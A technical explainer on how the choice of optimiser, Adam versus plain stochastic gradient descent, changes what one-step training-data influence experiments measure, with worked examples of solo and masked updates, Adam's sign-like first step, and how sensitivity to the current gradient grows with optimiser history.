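# How the choice of optimiser changes what single-step update experiments measure: Adam's sign-like first step and plain gradient descent

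## What a single-step update experiment measures

A single-step update experiment measures how a piece of training data influences a neural network. The researcher saves a copy of the model, trains it for one step on that data, and compares the model's outputs before and after. If the probability of a word goes up, the researcher credits the rise to the data in that step. These measurements help researchers trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, find mislabelled examples, and study how a language model learns from individual tokens (words and word fragments).

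The step is computed by an optimiser, the rule that turns training data into changes in the model. Most large models today are trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, but much of the theory of one-step influence assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is older and simpler. The two optimisers can give different results with the same model and data.

### The experiment and the two update rules

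Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, ran the experiment on language models partway through reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and the update is supposed to make right answers more likely. Cheng and colleagues computed the log-probability of every token in a batch of answers (the logarithm of the probability the model gives that token in its context) before and after one optimiser step. They used the training software for both measurements because the faster program that had generated the answers gives slightly different log-probabilities for the same model. One-step changes are small enough for this difference to matter. The threshold for counting a token as changed was 0.000001.

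Some definitions are needed to say what such a reading means. A network's parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is a score of how badly the model does on an item of data, and an item can be a whole example or a single token. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter: the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A batch is the set of items in one step. Write gₖ for the gradient of item k and G for the sum of the gradients over the batch. SGD then moves the parameters against G:

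θ′ = θ − ηG

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Most software averages the gradients over the batch, but the formula here sums them and folds the averaging factor into η, following *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024). A plain SGD step depends only on the current parameters and the current batch.

Adam does have a memory. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (the first moment, m) and one of the squared gradient (the second moment, v). At step t, with batch gradient Gₜ:

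mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)Gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)Gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ),  v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Squares, roots and divisions apply to each parameter separately. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small in the early steps, so the third line divides each by a factor that corrects for this (bias correction). Kingma and Ba suggest β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε only prevents division by zero. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and is not included in the averages.

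If every gradient were a hundred times larger, SGD's step would also be a hundred times larger, but Adam's would stay the same, apart from the tiny effect of epsilon, because m̂ and √v̂ grow by the same factor and cancel. Kingma and Ba count this as an advantage, and it does make the learning rate easier to choose in training. But it complicates measurement, because gradient size may be part of what the researcher wants to measure, and Adam's first step keeps little of the gradient except its sign.

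*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) treats the training state as the parameters together with both of Adam's moments, since two checkpoints (saved copies) with identical weights can lead to different next updates if their moments differ. A one-step experiment with Adam therefore has to specify the moments as well as the weights, while one with plain SGD needs only the weights.

### From one step to a sum of contributions

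Let f be the output under study, such as the loss on a test example. For a small step, the change in f is close to

f(θ′) − f(θ) ≈ ∇f · (θ′ − θ)

Here ∇f is the gradient of f, and the dot stands for the inner product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, point out that this approximation holds for any optimiser so long as the step is small. The optimiser enters only through θ′ − θ. Putting in SGD's step gives

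f(θ′) − f(θ) ≈ −η (∇f · g₁ + ∇f · g₂ + … + ∇f · gₙ)

Item k contributes −η ∇f · gₖ to the first-order change in f. These contributions add up exactly to that change because it is linear in the parameter movement and, under SGD, the movement is a scaled sum of the items' gradients. Both conditions are necessary. No term involves two items, so item k's contribution is the same whatever else is in the batch.

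Suppose a model has two parameters and a test loss f with gradient (1, 2). Let the learning rate η be 0.01, and let the batch hold item A with gradient (6, −1) and item B with gradient (−1, 2). The inner products with the test gradient are 6 − 2 = 4 for A and −1 + 4 = 3 for B. Multiplying by −η, A contributes −0.04 to the predicted change in f and B contributes −0.03. The batch gradient is the sum of the two item gradients, (5, 1). Its inner product with (1, 2) is 7, so the total predicted change is −0.07.

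To test the approximation on a real network, Garima and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images on a small digit classifier, and found a correlation of 0.978. On GPT-2, an early language model, Wang and colleagues report a relative error generally below 10%, falling below 4% when they include second-order terms. The digit comparison used batch totals, so errors on individual items could in principle have cancelled out. Still, both results suggest that at ordinary learning rates the first-order sum accounts for most of the change in loss in one SGD step.

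Each inner product also factors into sizes and an angle:

∇f · gₖ = |∇f| × |gₖ| × cos(angle between them)

The length |gₖ| is the size of the item's gradient, and the cosine is its alignment with f. In the example, A has length 6.1 and cosine 0.29, while B has length 2.2 and cosine 0.60. B is much better aligned with f, but A contributes more because its gradient is nearly three times as long.

Whether gradient size should count depends on the purpose. Garima and colleagues noticed that misclassified training examples, which have high loss and therefore large gradients, appeared highly influential for many different test examples, so they filtered them out to see a clearer pattern. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, normalises gradients so that sentences with large ones do not dominate. But size is useful for finding mislabelled images,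 which Garima and colleagues did by ranking each training example by its influence on its own loss. The two gradients are then identical, so the cosine is 1 and the score depends only on size. The first fifth of that ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two rival methods. The effect of an SGD step reflects both gradient size and the cosine, and the researcher can still divide out the size afterwards.

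The same algebra works token by token. In the setting of Cheng and colleagues, each token k carries a weight Aₖ that comes from the reward for its answer, positive for good answers and negative for bad ones. Training climbs towards higher reward, so the sign is now plus, and gₖ is the gradient of token k's log-probability. For a batch of N tokens, the log-probability of token j changes by about

(η/N) × (Aⱼ|gⱼ|² + Σ Aₖ gⱼ · gₖ)

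with the sum running over all the other tokens. The first term is the token's effect on itself. The rest is coupling, and it can outweigh the first term, in which case a token from a correct answer becomes less likely. *Behavior Injection* (2025) applies the same first-order reasoning to whole questions in reinforcement learning, under the name "per-step influence".

### Solo and masked updates

A researcher can measure an item's contribution by experiment, instead of computing it from the formula, in two ways. A solo update takes a step on the item alone. A masked update takes a step on the batch with the item removed from the loss, and the researcher subtracts the resulting change in f from the change produced by the full step. Wang and colleagues define U(S), for any subset S of the batch, as the change in f after an SGD step on S alone. The solo reading for item k is then U({k}), and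 the masked reading is U(batch) − U(batch without k).

Under SGD, the two measurements are equal to first order, both being −η ∇f · gₖ. In the example, the full step gives −0.07 and the step without A gives −0.03. The difference, −0.04, is what A gives on its own. This requires the loss to be divided by the same number in both steps. If the software averages over the remaining items instead, removing half the batch doubles the weight of the other half, and the difference between the full and masked steps no longer reflects only the removed items.

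At second order, the solo and masked readings differ by η² times a product of gₖ, the curvature of f, and the summed gradients of the other items. They differ, for example, when the batch holds many near-copies of an item, because each copy adds less once the others are there. Wang and colleagues assign credit by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an item's marginal effect over all subsets of the batch. At second order, this value lies exactly halfway between the two readings. Because the gap between the readings shrinks with the square of the learning rate, running both kinds of update at two learning rates can check whether the step was small enough, and this takes little compute.

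Under Adam, the effect of a batch can differ from the sum of its items' separate contributions even at first order. Adam's second-moment estimate includes the square of the batch gradient, so adding or removing one item rescales the step for all the others. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers a sum of separate contributions only by assuming that the optimiser's state is fixed. Cheng and colleagues masked chosen tokens and measured the effect on others. They switched to SGD for that experiment because Adam's first step is close to sign descent.

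### From one step to a whole run, and down to single tokens

Deep learning researchers first used the one-step formula largely as part of methods that cover many training steps. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, starts from an idealised run in which every step uses a single example. It credits each step's change in test loss to that example, so the credits add up exactly to the total fall in test loss over training. When a step uses a batch, there is no obvious way to divide the exact change among the examples, so TracIn divides the first-order approximation instead. Each example in a batch of size b gets the learning rate times 1/b times the inner product of its gradient and the test gradient. Few people store the parameters at every step, so the practical version sums inner products over a handful of checkpoints.

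Later reviewers have criticised each of these simplifications. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the assumption of single-example batches and plain SGD unrealistic, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. Garima and colleagues write that the formula should change for Adam, but they also expect the checkpoint version to keep its form across optimisers, and they applied it to a network trained with Adam in a demonstration on house prices.

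Measuring the influence of individual tokens raises a different difficulty from measuring that of whole examples. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training sequence counted slightly more, and they correct the inner product of gradients for the curvature of the loss. A sequence's gradient is a sum with one term per token position, so its influence can be split by position too. Grosse and colleagues caution that a position's share is not quite the influence of the token there, because it depends on activations that carry information from earlier tokens and on error signals that come back from later ones. If the network gathers information at punctuation marks, the method may attribute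 a phrase's influence to a comma.

Grosse and colleagues instead erase the token. When the token is a prediction target, they set its term in the loss to zero, which is also how a masked update removes a token. The token stays in the text as context for later tokens, so the experiment measures only what the model learns from predicting it, not from reading it. For tokens as inputs, they found no satisfying definition and settled for replacing the token's embedding, its numerical representation, with zeros. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) has since applied influence functions to single tokens in reasoning data.

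### Two questions about influence

Garima and colleagues present TracIn, a sum of inner products over checkpoints, as an account of the effect an example had during training. They say it also approximates the effect the example would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint, and in that sense it applies to examples the model never trained on.

The direction in which an item's gradient pushes the model is a separate question from what the item did in the training that actually took place. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction between a model's sensitivity to an item and the item's contribution to the model. Someone who has only the finished model cannot measure contribution, so Wei and colleagues propose measuring sensitivity by continuing training with and without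 the item, taking the difference in outputs, and averaging over random data orders. Simple inner products sometimes approximated that difference well at first, but the approximation got worse as training continued. A one-step measurement is thus good evidence of an item's immediate effect but weaker evidence of where a longer run would lead.

For the history question, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use an exact target in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They remove the item from the one step where it occurred, replay every later step with the same batches, and compare the final loss with that of the original run. Under AdamW, the removal changes the moments as well as the weights, and both changes affect later updates. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) tracks that response directly by perturbing one batch's gradient and measuring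 the effect on the loss over later steps.

For the push question, the researcher can choose an optimiser that passes the gradient through unaltered, whatever optimiser trained the model. For the history question, the optimiser that trained the model is part of what is being studied. Deng and colleagues note that SGD-based formulas assume the update is linear in the gradient, which is not true of AdamW. Ding and colleagues estimated the value of each training example by retraining on many subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of that difference may be noise, since Wang and colleagues describe retraining-based values as highly unstable when training is random. Their own derivation covers only SGD, which they used as a stand-in for Adam, and they judged that this worked in their experiments.

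## What Adam's first step does to each contribution

Adam's first step has an exact formula when the optimiser starts from a fresh state, with both moments at zero. Let g be the batch gradient for one parameter. After one step the moments are

m₁ = β₁ × 0 + (1 − β₁)g = (1 − β₁)g

v₁ = β₂ × 0 + (1 − β₂)g² = (1 − β₂)g²

Bias correction divides m₁ by 1 − β₁ and v₁ by 1 − β₂, which gives

m̂₁ = g,  v̂₁ = g²

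The square root of g² is |g|, the size of the gradient without its sign. The update is therefore

θ₁ = θ₀ − η g / (|g| + ε)

If |g| is much larger than ε, the fraction is very close to +1 or −1, and the parameter moves by η against the sign of its gradient. A gradient of 5 and a gradient of 0.0005 give almost exactly the same step. This holds for any β₁ and β₂, because they cancel out in the first step. A parameter whose gradient is exactly zero does not move. For example, the input embeddings of words that do not occur in the batch stay the same if the model keeps them separate from its output weights.

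Cheng and colleagues derive this formula and conclude that the relative contributions of individual tokens are "washed out" at the first step. *Revisiting the Initial Steps in Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimization* (2024) also describes the first step as sign descent, and attributes instability in training to the second moment starting at zero. How much size information the step destroys depends on whether the researcher runs a solo or a masked update, and on what else is in the batch.

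### Bias correction and epsilon

Leaving out bias correction multiplies the first step by (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂). This factor is the same for every parameter, so the step is still sign-like. At the default settings it is 0.1/0.0316, or about 3.16. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) reports that language-model training more often uses β₂ = 0.95. The factor is then 0.45. It grows quickly as β₂ approaches 1, reaching 10 at β₂ = 0.9999. This fits Kingma and Ba's report that omitting the correction with β₂ close to 1 leads to very large steps and often to divergence.

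Epsilon matters only for very small gradients. The fraction of a full step that a parameter takes depends on the ratio of |g| to ε:

| Gradient size | Fraction of a full step η |
|---|---|
| 100ε | 0.99 |
| 10ε | 0.91 |
| ε | 0.50 |
| 0.1ε | 0.09 |
| 0.01ε | 0.01 |

At the bottom of the table, the step is nearly proportional to the gradient. When |g| is far below ε, the denominator is almost equal to ε, so Adam behaves like SGD with learning rate η/ε, which is 100,000 for η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

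Cheng and colleagues state that the vast majority of parameters have gradients far above epsilon, though they give no measurements. Orvieto and Gower provide indirect support. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model at several values of epsilon and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity stayed between 21.6 and 21.9 for every value from 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹⁵, and rose to 23.3 at 10⁻³, so epsilon seems to have had little effect on the step until it was well above 10⁻⁶. However, these were full training runs with accumulated moments, and a single well-predicted token can have much smaller gradients than a whole batch.

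Software can also differ in where it adds epsilon. Kingma and Ba offer a faster ordering of the calculation, which adds epsilon to the square root of the uncorrected second moment. At the first step with default settings, this has the same effect as making epsilon about 32 times larger.

A researcher could restore proportionality by raising ε. If ε is 100 times the largest gradient in the model, every parameter's step is within 1% of proportional to its gradient. The learning rate η also has to rise, so that η/ε equals the SGD rate the researcher wants. The resulting step is almost the same as an SGD step, so it is simpler to use SGD.

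### Solo updates: the size of the item disappears

The scale of the gradients cancels in Adam's first step, so multiplying the loss by a positive constant does not change that step, except through epsilon. It therefore does not matter whether the software sums or averages the loss. Gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, does not change the step either, though it would distort an SGD measurement.

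The drawback is that a solo update no longer reflects the size of the item's gradient. In reinforcement learning, where the reward sets each token's weight, a token produces the same solo step whether its weight is 0.1 or 2. The step's length is also nearly constant. It is the learning rate η times the square root of the number of parameters that move, so at η = 10⁻⁶ almost any token moves a model with 7 billion parameters a distance of about 0.08.

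The last layer of a language model, for example, holds one row of weights for each word in the vocabulary. The model scores a word by taking the inner product of that word's row and a vector h that summarises the text so far, then turns the scores into probabilities. In the formula Cheng and colleagues use for this layer, the loss gradient for the correct next word's row is −(1 − p)h, where p is the probability the model gives that word. For any other word's row, the gradient is that word's probability times h.

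The factor 1 − p is 0.99 for a surprising token with p = 0.01, and 0.01 for a well-predicted token with p = 0.99. With the same h, SGD moves the correct word's row 99 times as far for the surprising token, while Adam's first step moves it equally far for both.

SGD lowers each wrong word's score in proportion to its probability, so the most likely wrong word's score falls the most. Adam's first step lowers the scores of all the wrong words by the same amount, even those with a probability of one in a million, as long as their gradients are well above epsilon. In this layer, Adam's step therefore widens the gap between the right word and all the others but leaves the ratios between the wrong words' probabilities unchanged.

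The size of the trained item's gradient can still affect a solo reading under Adam, because the reading also depends on the gradient of the output. If the researcher measures the trained token's own log-probability, that output has the same gradient as the item, up to sign. Under SGD the change is then η|g|², which grows with the square of the gradient's size. Under Adam it is η times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which grows in direct proportion to the gradient's size. Counting only the last layer, and if the wrong words share the remaining probability in the same proportions in both cases, the surprising token's log-probability rises about 9,800 times as much as the well-predicted token's under SGD, and 99 times as much under Adam. On any other output, the size of the trained item's gradient has no effect under Adam.

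Some researchers want to remove the effect of gradient size, so that examples with large gradients do not dominate. Dividing an SGD reading by the gradient's length does this more cleanly than taking signs. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, distinguish dividing a gradient by its length, which changes only the step's length, from taking signs, which also changes its direction. For a gradient of (10, 2, −0.2), the sign vector is (1, 1, −1), and the cosine between the two is only 0.69.

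### Masked updates: only sign flips matter

Under SGD, removing an item that adds d to a parameter's gradient changes that parameter's step by ηd, whatever the other items contribute. Under Adam, the change depends on how steep the function g/(|g| + ε) is at the batch gradient. Its derivative is

ε / (|g| + ε)²

With ε = 10⁻⁸ and a batch gradient of 1, this derivative is about 10⁻⁸. Real gradients are often much smaller, which makes the derivative larger, so percentages are more useful. A 1% change in the gradient g changes the step by about ε/(|g| + ε) percent. If the batch gradient is 10,000 times ε, removing an item that supplies a tenth of that gradient shortens the step by about 0.001%. The step changes noticeably only if removing the item reverses the sign of the batch gradient or brings it close to zero.

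A small example shows what this does to a set of contributions. A model has three parameters, and the output under study has gradient (1, 1, 1). Both optimisers use a learning rate of 0.01. The batch holds three items:

- A, with gradient (10, 2, −0.2)
- B, with gradient (1, −1, 0.3)
- C, with gradient (0.5, 0.5, 0.1)

The batch gradient is the sum of the contributions, (11.5, 1.5, 0.2). SGD changes the output by −0.01 × 13.2 = −0.132. All three gradient entries are positive, so Adam's first step lowers every parameter by 0.01 and changes the output by −0.03.

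Without A, the batch gradient is (1.5, −0.5, 0.4). The second component changes sign, and Adam's change in the output is only −0.01, so the removal effect of A is −0.02. Without B, the gradient is (10.5, 2.5, −0.1). The third component changes sign, and the removal effect is again −0.02. Without C, the gradient is (11, 1, 0.1). No component changes sign, so the removal effect is zero.

The table adds the solo readings and the Shapley values.

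| Item | SGD, solo or masked | Adam, masked | Adam, solo | Adam, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.118 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| B | −0.003 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| C | −0.011 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Sum of the items | −0.132 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Change from the full step | −0.132 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

A has about 39 times the effect of B under SGD, but their effects are equal under Adam. Most of A's effect under SGD comes from its largest gradient entry, the 10. Under Adam, removing A doesn't change the step for that parameter, because B and C keep the batch gradient there positive. B's whole effect under Adam comes from the third parameter, where the batch gradient is small and B's 0.3 determines its sign.

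The rankings also differ. Under SGD, A ranks first, then C, then B. In the masked Adam readings, A and B rank first and C last, while in the solo Adam readings C ranks first. A researcher using SGD can choose whichever of the two readings takes less compute, but the two readings give opposite rankings under Adam in this example.

Neither set of Adam readings adds up to the effect of the full step. Shapley values always do, but here they give the three items equal credit, so they do not recover the information about size.

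AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks the parameters by the same amount with or without an item. The decay therefore cancels out of a masked comparison but not out of a solo reading, from which the researcher has to subtract the effect of a step with decay alone.

### Does any information about size survive?

In a solo update, the overall size of the item's gradient has no effect on the step, apart from the effect of epsilon. In a masked update on a large batch, information about size is only partly lost, because an item with a larger gradient flips more signs. A calculation gives a rough idea of how much remains.

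Take one parameter, and let R be the summed gradient of all the other items. An item that adds d changes the sign only if R lies between 0 and −d. Suppose that R varies from batch to batch as a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, give a formula for the probability ρ that a Gaussian gradient has the same sign as its mean μ, when its standard deviation is σ:

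ρ = ½ + ½ erf(|μ| / (√2 σ))

Here erf is the error function, a standard integral of the Gaussian curve. With the item included, the batch gradient has mean d and standard deviation s. For positive d, the expected sign is therefore 2ρ − 1, and for small d this is

erf(d / (√2 s)) ≈ √(2/π) × d/s ≈ 0.8 d/s

Without the item, the expected sign is zero. Adding the item shifts it by an amount approximately proportional to d, as long as d is less than about half of s. If d is a tenth of s, the item flips the sign in about 4% of batches, and each flip changes the sign by 2, so the average shift is 0.08. For larger d the shift levels off, and it can never exceed 1.

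Adding up over parameters, with fᵢ for the output's gradient at parameter i, the expected removal effect is

−0.8 η Σ fᵢ dᵢ / sᵢ

SGD's removal effect is −η Σ fᵢ dᵢ. Adam's expected effect has the same form, except that each parameter's term is divided by the spread of the other items' gradients. Doubling an item's gradient still doubles its expected effect. But parameters whose gradients vary little across the other items count for more than they do under SGD, so the ranking of items can differ.

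This is an average over many possible batches, but a single experiment uses one batch, so the noise can be large. For example, suppose that the output gradient has the same size at every parameter and that dᵢ is 1% of sᵢ everywhere. Suppose also that the item is only slightly aligned with the output, so their signs agree at 50.5% of parameters and disagree at 49.5%. With a million independent parameters, the expected effect is only about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the noise. With 100 million, it is about 6 times the standard deviation, which makes the item's effect easy to distinguish from the noise.

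The parameters of a real model are not independent, though. In the last layer, for example, each entry of a token's gradient is the product of a number for a word and a number for an entry of h, so many signs tend to flip together. The effective number of independent parameters may therefore be far smaller than the total.

The size of the shift also depends on the assumption that R has zero mean. If R has mean μ, the shift is multiplied by exp(−μ²/2s²), which is 0.61 when the mean equals the spread and 0.01 when it is three times the spread. Roulet and Agarwala (2026), in *Per-example Gradients*, measured the squared mean and the variance in a language model with 151 million parameters. For Adam's batch gradients, the squared mean was larger than the variance at the start of training, and the two stayed within the same order of magnitude until the end. These figures are averages over all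 parameters, so individual parameters may differ considerably. They suggest that masked Adam updates lose more information about size at early checkpoints than at later ones.

The Gaussian shape is less critical. In general, the coefficient is twice the probability density of R at zero, so it depends on how often R falls close to zero. Kunstner and colleagues observed heavier tails in the gradient noise of language models than of image models. For the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian, the coefficient is 1.4 instead of 0.8.

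Under these assumptions, masked updates retain some information about size, but it is weighted differently for each parameter and contains a good deal of noise. A researcher could test this by masking the same item in many batches and averaging the results. One SGD step gives the unweighted quantity directly and without this noise.

### The sign of an average and the average of signs

Adam adds up the gradients in a batch before applying its sign-like operation. Reversing the order gives a different result, because taking the sign of each gradient first discards its size. Suppose nine examples each have a gradient of −0.1 for some parameter, and a tenth has a gradient of 2. The average gradient is 0.11, so its sign is positive, but the average of the ten signs is −0.8.

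Taking a solo Adam step for each item from the same saved model and averaging the steps gives the average of the signs. In the three-item example, the averaged solo steps change the output by −0.017, compared with −0.03 for the batch step. The solo steps therefore reflect a different training method, in which every item counts equally in the update to each parameter.

Roulet and Agarwala trained models with that method, which they call MicroSignSGD. They compared three orders of operation at a batch size of 64, tuning the learning rate for each:

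- SignEMA averages gradients over the batch, then over recent steps, and takes the sign last.
- SignSGD averages over the batch, takes the sign, and then averages the signs over recent steps.
- MicroSignSGD takes the sign of each example's gradient first and does all the averaging afterwards.

SignEMA trained best, followed by SignSGD. MicroSignSGD was much worse than both and had a noisier loss curve. Roulet and Agarwala suggest that this is partly because taking the sign makes weak signals weaker and strong signals stronger. By the Gaussian formula, if a gradient's mean is a tenth of its standard deviation, taking the sign lowers that ratio from 0.10 to 0.08, but if the mean is twice the standard deviation, the ratio rises from 2 to 3.2. Single examples usually give weak signals, so it is better to average their gradients before taking the sign.

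The same experiments included MicroAdam, a version of Adam that other researchers had proposed earlier. Its first step is not sign descent, because it averages the squared gradients of the individual examples instead of squaring the batch average. On the first step, it divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, so a parameter moves by the full η only if all the examples have the same gradient. For the ten examples above, the parameter would move by 17% of η.

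MicroAdam's first step therefore keeps some information about how much the examples agree. The contributions are still not additive, because each example also affects the denominator. MicroAdam trained less stably than Adam and reached a higher final loss, 3.16 compared with 3.06.

### How close Adam is to sign descent in general

Researchers had connected Adam with sign descent well before anyone raised the problem of one-step measurements. Balles and Hennig rewrite Adam's update, leaving out epsilon, as

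m / √v = sign(m) × 1 / √(1 + (v − m²)/m²)

The sign gives the direction for each parameter, and the second factor, which is between 0 and 1, damps the step. v − m² estimates the variance of the gradient across steps, so Adam takes shorter steps for parameters whose gradients vary a lot relative to their average. Balles and Hennig show that this factor is close to optimal for correcting a noisy sign if the gradients are Gaussian.

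The first step is an extreme case because, after bias correction, v̂₁ equals m̂₁². The variance estimate in the formula is therefore zero, and the step is not damped. The estimate is zero even when the gradient is noisy, because variance cannot be estimated from a single gradient.

Kunstner and colleagues explain that setting β₁, β₂ and ε to zero also turns every Adam step into sign descent, because each update then uses only the current gradient. A fresh state has the same effect on the first step at any value of β₁ and β₂, because there are no earlier gradients.

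Discarding the size of the gradient can help training, even though it complicates measurement. In *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020) explain that, to first order, gradient descent reduces the loss most among all steps of a given length, while sign descent reduces it most among all steps in which no single parameter moves more than a given amount. They find that sign descent has the advantage when the loss curves much more steeply in a few directions than in most others and those directions roughly line up with individual parameters.

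Language adds a further reason, because a few words are very common and most are rare. In the talk *Adam, Gradient Descent and Zipf's law*, Kunstner uses a simplified model in which each word has its own weight. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the word's frequency, so the weights for rare words hardly change. With sign descent the frequency cancels, and all the weights move at the same speed. In a simple model of word pairs with a vocabulary of 10,000, sign descent needs about a hundredth as many steps as gradient descent. A measurement based on SGD therefore gives more credit to frequent words than one based on a sign-based optimiser would, which matters if the researcher wants to know what happened in a real training run with Adam.

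The evidence on how much of Adam's performance comes from the sign is mixed. Balles and colleagues trained small image networks with altered versions of Adam that either shuffled the damping factors among the parameters or replaced them with their average. Both versions performed much like the original, which suggests that the individual factors matter little. Kunstner and colleagues compared optimisers at different batch sizes on two image tasks and three language tasks. When each step used the entire dataset, sign descent with momentum (a running average over steps) closed most of the gap between gradient descent and Adam. With small batches, sign descent could be worse than plain SGD. They looked mainly at training loss, and limited computing power restricted the large-batch runs to the early part of training.

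Orvieto and Gower made a more demanding comparison, tuning the methods over hundreds of training runs in total, including 200 for Adam and 70 for Signum. Their final perplexities for the model with 160 million parameters were:

| Optimiser | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Adam | 21.86 |
| Signum (sign of the averaged gradient) | 23.23 |
| SignSGD (sign of each batch gradient) | 36.78 |
| SGD with momentum | 53.62 |

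Signum, also called SignEMA, closes 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam, but Adam still reached Signum's final performance with three quarters of the training. Orvieto and Gower attribute the remaining difference to the variance term in Adam's denominator. Replacing this term with a constant brought little or no improvement over Signum, so the term has to adapt to the gradients.

This result may be compatible with the shuffling experiment, although the two seem to conflict. Balles and colleagues shuffled and averaged the factors separately within each weight matrix or similar group, so each group kept its own average level of damping. In a small artificial problem that imitates a language model, Orvieto and Gower found that the variance term differed in scale between groups of parameters. Differences between groups may matter more than differences within them. The image networks were also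 much simpler than language models, in which Adam's advantage over SGD is larger.

Resetting Adam's moments before every step would turn it into sign descent on each batch gradient, with no averaging over steps. The nearest method in the table is SignSGD, whose perplexity is far above Adam's. Adam's advantage over SignSGD comes from averaging over steps and variance-based damping, which both need a history of gradients that a fresh step lacks.

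## What changes once Adam has a history

Adam's first step is the worst one for measuring contributions. After more steps, earlier gradients supply most of the second moment, so the size of the current gradient no longer cancels out. The step becomes nearly linear in the current gradient, though with a different weight for each parameter. One-step experiments often don't benefit from this because they start from a newly initialised optimiser state.

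### How sensitivity to the current gradient grows

Each bias-corrected moment is a weighted average over the current step and all earlier ones. Ding and colleagues write out the weight of the current step, which at step t is

a = (1 − β₁) / (1 − β₁ᵗ) in m̂, and b = (1 − β₂) / (1 − β₂ᵗ) in v̂

Suppose that a parameter had the same gradient g at every earlier step, and that its gradient is now x. Leaving out epsilon, Adam moves the parameter by −η times

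((1 − a)g + ax) / √((1 − b)g² + bx²)

If x rises slightly above a positive g, both the top and the bottom of this fraction grow. The top grows in proportion to a and the bottom in proportion to b, so at x = g the sensitivity of the fraction to x is

(a − b) / |g|

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the values are:

| Step | Weight in m̂ (a) | Weight in v̂ (b) | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
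| 2 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.100 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.089 |
| Long run | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.099 |

In the long run, removing an item that supplies a tenth of the batch gradient shortens the step by about 1%, compared with 0.001% in the earlier first-step example. With β₂ = 0.95, which is common in language-model training, the long-run difference is 0.05 instead of 0.099, because the current gradient has more weight in the denominator.

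The formula applies only to small changes around g. The next table gives the whole fraction for larger changes, and its last row keeps the denominator fixed at |g|.

| Step | x = 0 | x = g | x = 2g | x = 10g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Long run | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.81 |
| Fixed denominator | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.90 |

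At step 10, a gradient ten times the usual size makes the step shorter because it raises the denominator of Adam's update more than the numerator. A few steps of history are therefore not enough to make the step size scale with the gradient if some batches have unusually large gradients. After many steps, the response is close to linear even for the tenfold gradient.

Real gradients vary from batch to batch, and this helps. The general formula for the sensitivity is

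(a − b × u × x/√v̂) / √v̂, where u = m̂/√v̂

For a constant positive gradient, u and x/√v̂ both equal 1, which gives the earlier result. When gradients often change sign, they partly cancel in m̂ but not in v̂, so u is small. In a training run that Ding and colleagues examined, the median of u soon fell to around 0.01. At that size the subtracted term is negligible, and the sensitivity is about 0.1/√v̂. The subtracted term doesn't shrink in this way on a fresh first step, because u is always 1 or −1 there.

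Because u is typically 0.01, a fresh Adam step also moves the median parameter about 100 times as far as an ordinary step at the same learning rate. A learning rate that suits training may therefore be too large for a one-step experiment with a fresh state. This problem is separate from the loss of gradient size.

Ding and colleagues also tested how much accuracy they lose by treating the denominator as fixed. Their simplified scores correlated at 0.98 with scores from the full formula. When they repeated the comparison on 50 examples from the first ten steps of training, the correlation was only 0.75. A drop like this is expected from the tables, although the second test was small.

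### A different weight for each parameter

With a long history, item k in the batch contributes approximately

−0.1 η Σ fᵢ gₖᵢ / √v̂ᵢ

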